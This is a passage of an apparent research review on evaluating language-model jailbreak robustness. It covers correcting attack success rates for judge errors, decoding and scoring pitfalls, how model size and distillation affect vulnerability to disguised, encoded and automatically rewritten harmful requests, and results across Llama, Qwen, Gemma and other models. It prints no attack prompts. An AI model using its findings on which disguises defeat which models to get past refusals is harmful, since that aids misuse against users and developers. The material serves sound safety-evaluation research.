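Judge errors also bias the attack success rate (ASR). Let the sensitivity Se be the share of truly harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and the specificity Sp the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. The observed ASR then mixes correct detections with false alarms:

observed ASR = Se × true ASR + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true ASR)

Solving for the true ASR gives

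true ASR = (observed ASR + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It is a standard way to estimate, from an imperfect test, how common a condition is, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The table uses an invented judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| Observed ASR | Corrected ASR | Flagged replies that are truly harmful |
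|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 34% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 98% |

At a low ASR, most flagged replies can be false alarms. The model with an observed ASR of 6% looks twice as unsafe as the one with 3%, but after correction for the judge's errors, its ASR is four times as high. At 50%, the correction raises the ASR, because the judge misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags.

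The correction is least reliable for safe models. If the 98% specificity comes from 200 harmless replies, of which the judge mislabelled four, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. For an observed ASR of 3%, the corrected value could then be between 0% and 2.7%. For an observed ASR of 50%, the range is only 53% to 55%. Sensitivity matters more at this higher ASR. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected value would rise from 54.5% to 62%.

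If the observed ASR is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such values to zero. Such a zero is not evidence that the model is safe. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking conversations with transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula cannot recover defects from an observed rate of zero, whatever sensitivity and specificity it uses.

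*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, as it is for a weak judge. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected ASR. If the judge guesses at random, the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined.

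Using the same sensitivity and specificity for every model assumes that the judge grades all the models' replies equally accurately. Suppose two models are both harmful 10% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 98% on one model's replies and 93% on the other's. The observed ASRs are 10.8% and 15.3%, and the gap comes entirely from the judge. The assumption often looks doubtful in practice. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that agreement between judge and human fell as a model's ASR rose. Evaluators therefore need human labels for replies from each model they compare.

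### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make an ASR comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. In their medical example, it would be a mistake to call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing one model's any-of-ten ASR with another's single-reply ASR is the same mistake.

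The other condition, measurement validity, requires that the test measure what it is supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard of harm it is meant to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a policy. The standard itself can also be bad. For example, counting every reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure would be precise and easy to measure but would have nothing to do with safety. Larger samples narrow the confidence intervals but fix none of these problems, because they reduce only the error due to chance.

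Attacks make it harder to measure safety accurately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 model replies and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges. The replies came from four open-weight models given 100 HarmBench requests, some sent plainly and others disguised by several attack methods. Averaged over conditions, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation studies had reported high agreement with humans. The paper attributes the drop to differences between the replies in those studies and the replies in attack tests. Attacks can produce distorted text, each model has its own style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others.

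The coin-flip result comes from replies that are hard to grade. People labelled only replies that another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Plain refusals are the easiest replies to grade and the most common in ordinary safety tests, so the same four judges would do much better on a full set of replies. The result is no reason to discard ASRs from plain requests, but it casts serious doubt on small differences between attacks.

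Most of the replies that the StrongREJECT judge flagged may have been harmless. The paper counts 1,437 of them as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages, listing 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that replies become rarer as their harm score rises. If so, only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. Some of the attacks sampled thousands of replies per request, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

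Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if it complied only partially or its instructions would not work. A judge that counts only usable help as harmful would disagree with them on many replies while being correct by its own standard. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines this source of variation in papers on attacks, which apply different criteria of harm.

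Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying each reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the judge missed. The precision has to be measured on the same model and test as the ASR. The same judge can have a precision of 34% on one model and 98% on another purely because the second model gives harmful replies more often (see the last column of the table above).

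### Replies that the scorer cannot read

Decoding settings can change a score by changing how well a model keeps to the required answer format. This caused the 40-point gap between greedy decoding and sampling that *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports for an 8B model specialised in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity benchmark's paper specified sampling at temperature 1.0, but its released program used greedy decoding by default. Anyone who compared the paper's results with their own run of the program would have mistaken a formatting problem for a large difference in knowledge.

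Other settings can distort scores even more. In the same audit, one benchmark stopped generation at the first line break, which cut off a Qwen model during its reasoning and left no answer to mark. Removing that rule and giving the model enough room to finish raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, so a Gemma model that gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, scored 100% instead of the 0.2% it would have scored if all 1,000 questions had counted.

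An unreadable reply usually makes a model look worse on a knowledge test, but it can make the model look safer on a safety test, as garbled replies at very high temperatures do. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies, 400 refusals and 500 empty replies. Its ASR is 10% of all replies but 20% of the readable ones. The 10% figure describes what users of that setup receive, while the 20% figure is closer to what they would receive if someone fixed the setup. Evaluators should publish the number of unreadable replies so that readers can calculate both.

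### Separating the model, the server and the judge

Four tests on the same prompts can separate most of these effects for an open-weight model.

| Test | What can change the label |
|---|---|
| Grade one stored reply twice | judge |
| Run greedy decoding twice with batch-invariant kernels | judge |
| Run greedy decoding twice in batches of different sizes with ordinary kernels | server, judge |
| Sample with two seeds at temperature 1 with batch-invariant kernels | sampling, judge |

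The two runs in the second test should give identical text. If they don't, something else in the setup has changed, such as the hardware or software version, and the other tests are not yet worth running. In the last two tests, subtracting the regrading disagreement from the two-run flip rate leaves the effect of the server or of sampling, plus any errors the judge makes consistently on particular wordings.

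Batch-invariant kernels are slower, but not prohibitively so. In a trial by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short replies from an 8B model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, another serving program. Evaluators who want to know what users will experience should also test with the real service's kernels and batch sizes, as Kadadekar recommends, and include some capability questions for comparison.

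Only the provider can choose the kernels of a hosted model, so repeated greedy runs measure the server's effect together with any unannounced change to the model. Sending requests for all models and settings in mixed order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, at least prevents a change in the service over the day from being mistaken for an effect of temperature.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* recommends keeping the judge's model, prompt and decoding settings fixed, and storing every raw reply. Evaluators can then try a different judge or scoring rule on the same text, so any change in the score must come from the grading. Evaluators should also hide from the judge which setting produced each reply.

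Human checks should cover both flagged and unflagged replies. When the ASR is low, reading every flagged reply is more efficient than estimating specificity. At an observed ASR of 3%, only 30 of 1,000 replies are flagged, so a person can read them all and count the false alarms. Missed harmful replies are harder to rule out. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged replies are all harmless, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful. For a model this safe, that could double the true ASR.

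## Model size within a family

Developers usually train the different sizes of a model in similar ways, so comparing them should show how size affects safety. Some published comparisons find that larger models are safer, others find that they are less safe, and one finds that size affects safety only up to about four billion parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced HarmBench in 2024, tested families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Pal, they found no link between size and robustness within a family, and argued that training data and procedure matter more. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models without explicit safety training were not consistently harder to attack. But when the researchers trained models to resist attacks, larger models learned more from each example.

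### Evidence that larger models are safer

Pal gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests twice, first as plain text from AdvBench and HarmBench and then disguised with published templates. The requests cover five topics in equal numbers: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and material related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table's last column gives the share of replies to disguised requests that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

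| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain | ASR, disguised | Log-odds shift | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 31.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 12.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 1.4% |
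| Gemma 2 | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 | 21.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 9.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B (13B active) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B active) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 | 0.6% |

In both families with several sizes, the attack success rate (ASR) falls with every increase in size. For Qwen 2.5, the ASR on disguised requests is 70.8% at 0.5B, 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. Sampling error is at most about five points either way, so these falls are too large to be due to chance. On plain requests the models' ASRs are much closer together, and the difference between Qwen's 0.5B and 7B models (11.8% and 8.8%) could be due to chance.

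Disguise appears to do far more damage to small models. It added 59.0 points to the ASR of Qwen 2.5 0.5B but only 10.8 points to that of the 72B model. However, the small model also started from a higher ASR, and the same weakening of refusals moves a rate of 12% by more points than a rate of 2%. Pal therefore compares odds instead. If p_0 is a model's ASR on plain requests and p_d its ASR on disguised ones, then

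log-odds shift = ln(p_d / (1 − p_d)) − ln(p_0 / (1 − p_0))

The shift is between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models, so disguise multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 5.7 to 18. For Qwen 2.5 72B the factor was 7.9. The same factor would have taken the 0.5B model from 11.8% to 51% harmful answers, so about two thirds of its rise follows from its starting level. In the two-option model at temperature 1, if every prompt had the same margin, a shift of 2 would mean that disguise lowered the margin in favour of refusal by 2.

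The six models below 8B have an average shift of 2.33, against 2.00 for the other six. This difference may come entirely from the judge's errors. Pal used the Rogan–Gladen correction to recalculate the shifts for a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.03. Nobody measured these error rates, but if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless replies, the plain ASRs of the safest models would consist entirely of false alarms. The data are better evidence that disguise weakens models of all sizes by a similar amount than that it weakens small models more.

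The 12 models rank in almost the same order on plain and disguised requests, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Testing with plain requests would therefore be enough to find the weak models in this group, but it would greatly understate how often they fail on disguised requests. It also could not rank the best models, since Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave only about seven harmful replies to the 400 plain requests.

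### Phi and Mixtral

Two models don't fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, but its ASR under disguise is less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B and also half that of Qwen 2.5 7B. Its lead is uneven across topics. On the weapons-related requests its ASR was 27.3%, slightly above the 25.2% of Qwen 2.5 7B, while on cybercrime it was 30.4% against 53.2%. (Each topic has only 80 requests, so these figures could be off by up to 11 points.)

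Pal also measured how clearly the internal activations of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen 2.5 0.5B separate refusals from compliance. On plain requests, the separation was about four times as large in Phi as in Qwen. Disguising the requests reduced it by 41% in Phi and by 77% in Qwen, where almost none was left. This fits Phi's lower ASR, but Phi is more than seven times the size of that Qwen model, so either training or size could have preserved the separation. Comparing Phi with the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B would have been more informative.

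Mixtral 8x7B has a high ASR for a 47B model, at 41%, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 13 billion parameters per token. Linear interpolation between Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, using the log-odds of ASR and the logarithm of model size, gives an ASR of about 38% for a 13B model and 17% for a 47B model. Mixtral's active parameter count therefore predicts its ASR well. This may be a coincidence, because Mixtral is also the oldest model in the study. The mixture-of-experts design probably doesn't explain the high ASR, since DeepSeek-V3 also uses it and has one of the lowest ASRs.

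### Size and the way models run

Pal's larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Pal ran the six models below 8B on a free Google cloud processor, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The others ran on providers' servers, which may filter requests or replies. Pal used each model's default decoding settings, which were temperature 0.6 for the small Llama models, 0.7 for the small Qwen models, greedy decoding for Phi, and the provider's defaults for most of the hosted models. The small Llama models are also from generation 3.2, while the 70B model is from 3.1.

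Pal notes that the study did not include the decisive test, which would be to run one model both ways. But a side experiment comes close. To find out whether a user's location affects the ASR, Pal sent disguised requests from five cities to Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B through OpenRouter, a request-forwarding service. Location made no detectable difference. Averaged over the cities, the hosted Qwen model had an ASR of 47.6%, compared with 51.2% for the compressed version, and the hosted Phi model had an ASR of 30.4%, compared with 25.4% for its compressed version.

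The two experiments used slightly different disguised requests, because the location test drew on only one of the two template collections. This probably matters little, since DeepSeek-V3, which ran through OpenRouter both times, had almost the same ASR in both (11.8% and 12.0%). Changing how a model ran therefore seems to have moved its ASR by about five points at most, and not always in the same direction. Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B differ by 39 points, so compression and hosting can explain only a small part of that gap.

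The conflict with HarmBench is more likely due to differences in the attacks or the models' training than to the range of model sizes tested. Pal's templates are fixed texts, whereas many HarmBench attacks search for wording that works on a particular model. Pal suggests that the size effect may have appeared because the study included much smaller models than HarmBench did, but the fall from 51.2% to 12.6% occurs between 7B and 72B, almost exactly the range in which HarmBench found no effect.

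### Evidence that larger models are less safe

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts from five benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, and followed each developer's recommended sampling settings. The models answered the original prompts, some of which were already disguised, and answered them again under four added attack conditions. To reduce grading noise, the researchers had a judge label each reply nine times and used the majority label.

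A model's score on a benchmark is its highest ASR under any condition, and its overall ASR is the average of these scores over the five benchmarks. By this measure, Li and colleagues found no general link between size and safety. Larger models were less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families and among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while larger Gemma 3 models were safer. They conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open-source families, but they describe a trend for only five of the 13. The GPT-OSS trend is based on just two models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

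The worst-case score also depends mostly on one kind of attack. For models that answered without reasoning first, the most effective condition raised the average ASR by about 41 points, while placing the same text in a different position raised it by only 5. The size trends therefore mainly describe how models respond to the strongest attack, and could differ for the plain requests that most benchmarks use.

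Which Qwen 3 model was safer depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. On SORRY-Bench without the added attacks, the 32B model gave fewer unsafe replies than the 8B model when both answered directly (7.0% against 8.8%), but more when both reasoned first (21.9% against 15.6%). Li and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. For final answers alone, the gap was less than two points (13.3% against 11.5%), so most of the larger model's disadvantage comes from its reasoning, which many services never show to users.

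Pal cites another result in which the larger model was also more vulnerable, from a 2026 survey of GPT and DeepSeek models. Among models distilled from DeepSeek, an attack that automatically searches for effective text succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5B parameters and 55% at 32B.

### Gemma 3 in two studies

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports the clearest rise with size. It generates new test prompts instead of reusing public ones, which models may have seen in training. About half of its 1,768 safety prompts are based on a database of real AI incidents, and the rest are altered versions of harmful requests. The table shows the share of unsafe replies from the four Gemma 3 models, overall and for three of the harm categories.

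| Gemma 3 model | All prompts | Cyber threats | Violence | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 11.9% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 11.0% |

The SSP-Bench rate more than doubles between 1B and 12B, far more than chance would produce with this many prompts. Li and colleagues found that Gemma 3 became safer as it grew, but they based this on only the 12B and 27B models. The SSP-Bench rate also falls slightly between those two sizes, so the studies agree where they overlap. This agreement is weak evidence, because the fall is only 1.1 points, about what chance would produce, and unsafe replies about violence continued to rise.

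The trend hardly appears on the older, fixed tests that Deniz and colleagues use as their baseline, where the 1B model has a safety score of 93.3% and the 27B model 92.2%. Fixed tests could miss a real difference because nearly every model now scores well on them. The generated test could also exaggerate the difference, because its selection step favours difficult prompts on which models disagree. That step used an earlier panel of models that included Gemma 2 at 9B and 27B. If the larger Gemma 3 models share weaknesses with those Gemma 2 models, the selection would have favoured prompts that expose them.

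The size of the effect is also uncertain because SSP-Bench gives two very different safety figures for Gemma 3 27B. The main results list 85.5% of its replies as safe, but a table comparing two judges lists only 13.5% with the same judge, so the two figures can't describe the same set of replies. The table leaves out the smaller Gemma 3 models, so it can't show whether the trend would hold in that comparison.

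The other families in SSP-Bench don't show the same pattern as Gemma. Qwen 3.5 is almost equally safe at every size from 4B to 122B, with 98.6% to 99.1% of replies safe. Llama 3.3 70B is the least safe of all 24 models in the main results, with 48.3% of replies unsafe. Llama's 8B model is somewhat safer, but safety doesn't improve further in the 3B and 1B models.

### A plateau near four billion parameters

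In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, grouped the tests into nine areas, and averaged the area scores into an overall score. Within families, they found that the overall score rises almost linearly with size up to about 4B parameters and then levels off. They suggest that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles, and that above 4B the method of safety training matters more than size. Most of them also worked on SSP-Bench, which takes its fixed baseline from aiXamine, so the two papers are not independent.

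However, the overall score covers more than refusing harmful requests. Only two of the nine areas test this, one mostly with plain requests and one with disguised ones. The other seven cover privacy, bias, secure programming, factual accuracy, unnecessary refusals and two kinds of robustness on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. The table shows the overall score and the scores for four of the areas. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

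| Model | Overall | Harmful requests, mostly plain | Harmful requests, disguised | Avoiding needless refusals | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 53.5 | 84.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 49.2 | 90.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 94.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 | 81.9 | 46.9 |
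| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 94.3 | 58.3 | 93.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 55.4 | 90.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 78.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 78.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 71.5 |

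The overall scores only partly support a plateau at 4B. Qwen 3.5 gains 14 points up to 4B and 3 points beyond it, and Llama gains little beyond 3B. But Gemma 3 gains almost as much from 4B to 12B (4.0 points) as from 1B to 4B (4.3 points).

On disguised requests, Gemma 3 and Llama become less safe as they grow, although their overall scores rise because they improve in other areas. Only Qwen 3.5 plateaus, after a 36-point jump between 2B and 4B. That jump and a similar gain in factual accuracy account for about three quarters of the increase in Qwen's overall score between those sizes. A gradual increase in capacity seems unlikely to have caused such a sudden jump. The two models may have had different safety training or different default reasoning settings.

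Qwen 3.5's 11-point fall on mostly plain requests at the same step is misleading for a different reason, which is that the score combines two kinds of test. The 4B, 9B and 27B models score above 98 on all seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but between 29 and 48 on the two tests that use content-moderation systems. SSP-Bench found that the ranking of models by all nine tests had almost no correlation with their ranking on newly generated prompts (a Kendall's tau of −0.016), while the seven refusal tests alone gave a tau of 0.67.

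### When a model is too weak to be harmful

A model gives a harmful answer only if it tries to comply and has the ability to do so. For one prompt,

harmful-response probability = P(tries to comply) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Safety training mainly lowers the first factor. The second factor may be low for a small model simply because its answers are vague, wrong or confused. The table gives an invented example.

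| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to comply | 40% | 15% |
| Succeeds, if it tries | 20% | 90% |
| Gives a usable harmful answer | 8% | 13.5% |

The small model would be rated far less safe by a judge that flags every attempt to comply, but safer by one that flags only usable help. The 8% is the better estimate of the harm the small model can do today, but most of the safety it reflects would disappear if a developer made the model more capable without changing its refusal training.

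Deniz and colleagues describe one such exchange, in which a prompt asked how to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators would not remove them. Gemma 3 27B gave detailed advice, which the judge labelled unsafe. The 1B model did not refuse either, but its general suggestions about phrasing would not have helped much, and the judge labelled them safe. In another exchange, about manipulating a colleague, the 1B model refused outright, while the 27B model gave full instructions after a strong disclaimer. Refusals therefore explain part of the 1B model's lower rate of unsafe replies, but two examples aren't enough to tell how much.

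Other scores from the same models suggest that the small model's advantage on harmful requests comes partly from being less capable. On SSP-Bench's factual questions, Gemma 3 1B was right in 46% of its attempts and the 27B model in 86%, so the small model would probably make more mistakes in harmful instructions too. It is also more cautious in general. In the aiXamine tests above, Gemma's score for avoiding needless refusals rises from 84.3 at 1B to 94.6 at 27B. Some of the small model's advantage may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

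A model can also fail to answer a disguised request because it doesn't understand it. One of the three tests behind the disguised column in aiXamine sends requests in encoded form. A weak model may reply with something irrelevant, and a judge that looks for harmful content would count this as resistance. A strong model can understand the encoded request and comply. Li and colleagues found that encoded requests raised the ASR of Qwen3-Next 80B, one of the safer models in their study, more than fourfold.

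Confused replies can also make a small model look more dangerous than it is. Pal's judge sometimes labelled a reply as harmful although a separate check found it unclear. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the ASR and the share of unclear replies add up to 101.9%, so some replies must have been counted as both. Pal therefore made the worst-case assumption that every unclear reply had been wrongly counted in the ASR, and subtracted them all. The table gives the results for the two families, and a second version that also removes the unclear replies from the total.

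| Model | ASR, disguised | Unclear replies counted as harmless | Unclear replies left out of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.6% | 40.9% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 36.4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 15.3% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 39.7% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2% | 38.9% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.6% | 11.2% | 11% |

Under every rule, the 70B and 72B models are much safer than the others in their families. The difference between Qwen's 0.5B and 7B models is less certain. It is 20 points in the original ASR, 13 points among clear replies, and less than one point if unclear replies count as harmless. Counting unclear replies as harmless also lowers Phi-3.5-mini's ASR to 16.2%, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B's.

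A small model may fail a harmful task because it lacks the ability to do it. Evaluators can check for this by giving each model harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as explaining a legal chemical process instead of an illegal one. If a small model fails the harmless version too, its failure on the harmful one is not evidence of safety training.

### Why the studies disagree

Pal's study and aiXamine both compare Llama 3.2 1B with a 70B model, with opposite results. Under Pal's templates, the 1B model failed on 65.6% of requests and a 70B Llama model on 17.4%. In aiXamine's disguised tests, the 1B model failed 32.4% of the time and a 70B model 52.2%. A difference in size range can't explain this, since both studies cover the same range.

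How Pal's judge treated unclear replies explains only part of the reversal. Even if all of those replies are counted as harmless, the 1B model in Pal's study fails more than twice as often as the 70B model. The large models also come from different releases, 3.1 in Pal's study and 3.3 in aiXamine, so a change in Meta's post-training could explain some of the rest.

Both studies used disguised requests, so the kind of disguise is probably more important than whether there was one. Pal's templates are fixed and widely published, and developers may have trained their larger or newer models on similar texts. One of aiXamine's tests uses a language model that keeps rewriting a request until it works, and another uses encoded requests. Recognising well-known templates helps a model less against these attacks, and encoded requests work only on models that can decode them. The distilled DeepSeek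 models, which were easier to attack at larger sizes, were also tested with an attack that searches for effective text.

Differences between model sizes are smaller on plain requests, but here too the studies disagree on whether larger models are safer. In aiXamine, Gemma's score for mostly plain requests falls by about one point between 1B and 27B, and Llama's falls by about three between 1B and 70B. In Pal's study, the ASR on plain requests falls from 16.0% to 3.4% as the Llama models get larger. A 2026 study of 63 small models, cited by Pal, found a stronger effect in the same direction, with a 1.6B model about four times as easy to attack with direct requests as a 12B model of the same family.

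The range of sizes tested matters more for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Gemma 3 is less safe at 12B than at 1B, but its safety changes little between 12B and 27B. On disguised requests, Qwen 3.5 is much safer at 4B than at 2B, but sizes above 4B add almost no further benefit. Two sizes are therefore too few to establish a trend for a whole family.

Decoding settings are probably the least important explanation for the differences between sizes. In the hosted models that Zhang and colleagues tested, changing temperature and top-p moved the average rate of unsafe replies by at most 2.5 points, compared with differences of 20 to 50 points between sizes in Pal's study and aiXamine. Uncontrolled settings matter more for small differences, such as the one point between Gemma 3 12B and 27B. They could also matter for Phi-3.5-mini, the only one of the models below 8B that used greedy decoding by default.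 Running it at temperature 0.7 as well would have shown whether any of its lead came from greedy decoding.

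## How much training explains at a fixed size

Studies of model size usually assume that models in the same family had the same safety training, so any difference in their safety must come from size. Deniz and colleagues make this assumption when they say that the models within each of the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families share an architecture and post-training and differ only in size. The conflicting size trends show that safety differs clearly within some families and hardly at all within others. The claim of shared training is easier to check because developers publish technical reports, and at least one report contradicts it.

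### How developers train the small models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which Deniz and colleagues cite in support of their claim, describes a separate process for the small models, distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Alibaba used it for the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models and for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters. The teachers were the Qwen 3 models with 32 and 235 billion parameters.

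Alibaba's distillation has two phases. In the off-policy phase, the teachers write replies and the student learns to reproduce them. In the on-policy phase, the student writes the replies itself, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's probabilities for the same text. The measure of the remaining difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the form that Deniz and colleagues use, it is

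D = Σ_i t_i ln(t_i / s_i)

where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal, a willing answer and a question probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the student gives them 63%, 23% and 14%. Then D is about 0.12. If training brought D down to zero, the student would have the teacher's exact odds of refusing, not just its usual decision.

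Distillation does not by itself make a small model less safe. If the training prompts include enough harmful requests, the student should learn the teacher's refusals too. But comparing Qwen 3 8B with Qwen 3 32B, as Li and colleagues do, cannot isolate the effect of size, because the larger model may have been the smaller one's teacher. Comparisons among the five distilled dense models isolate it better. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same distillation process for the small models of a later series that handles images as well as text.

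The known training differences between the Gemma 3 models are in pretraining. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used distillation in pretraining and trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens, the 12B on 12 trillion, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 1B on 2 trillion. The largest model was trained on seven times as much text as the smallest, but only about a quarter as much per parameter. The refusal training could still have been the same for all four. If so, comparing them would show the combined effect of more parameters and more text, which is what users get when they choose a bigger model. It would not show the effect of parameters alone.

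For Llama, shared training is already doubtful because the sizes come from different releases, between which Meta may have changed its post-training.

### Same size, different training

The effect of training is easier to see when size stays fixed. DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model R1 into several existing open-weight models, and Li and colleagues tested some of them before and after distillation. In one of the study's milder attack conditions, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 70B on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, or from about 41 of the 520 requests to about 305. The odds of a harmful answer rose 16.5-fold, close to the largest effect that disguising requests had on any model in Pal's study.

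Li and colleagues conclude that distillation on reasoning data generally weakens safety, but their other results are mixed. Two of the starting models, Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, were base models without instruction training, so they already refused few requests before distillation. Qwen 3 8B became safer in one condition after distillation. The table gives the share of unsafe replies on SORRY-Bench when the models reason before answering. A reply counts as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe.

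| Model | Milder attack condition | Stronger attack condition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, distilled from R1 | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B (mixture of experts), April 2025 | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B (mixture of experts), July 2025 | 2.0% | 15.2% |

In the milder condition, going from 8B to 32B raised the rate by 6.5 points, while the rate for Alibaba's July release of the 30B model was 14.8 points lower than for the April version of the same size. The July model is a specialised reasoning model, whereas the April version can answer with or without reasoning. Their post-training therefore differs as a whole, so the drop does not prove that better refusal training made the July model safer.

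Deniz and colleagues report a larger fall after distillation from R1, from 56.9 to 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, this score measures accuracy on classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, when the text has been altered to cause mistakes. It does not measure compliance with harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of an on-policy phase. They argue that DeepSeek's student models became overconfident and sensitive to small changes in the text because they learned only from the teacher's replies.

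Many of the model's replies probably contained no answer the scorer could read, which may be a simpler explanation for much of the fall. Most of these tasks have two or three possible answers, so even guessing would score far above 2.6. On sentiment tasks with changes of style, the same model fell from 79.4 to 10.0, which is also worse than guessing. The tests limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which could have cut the model off while it was still reasoning.

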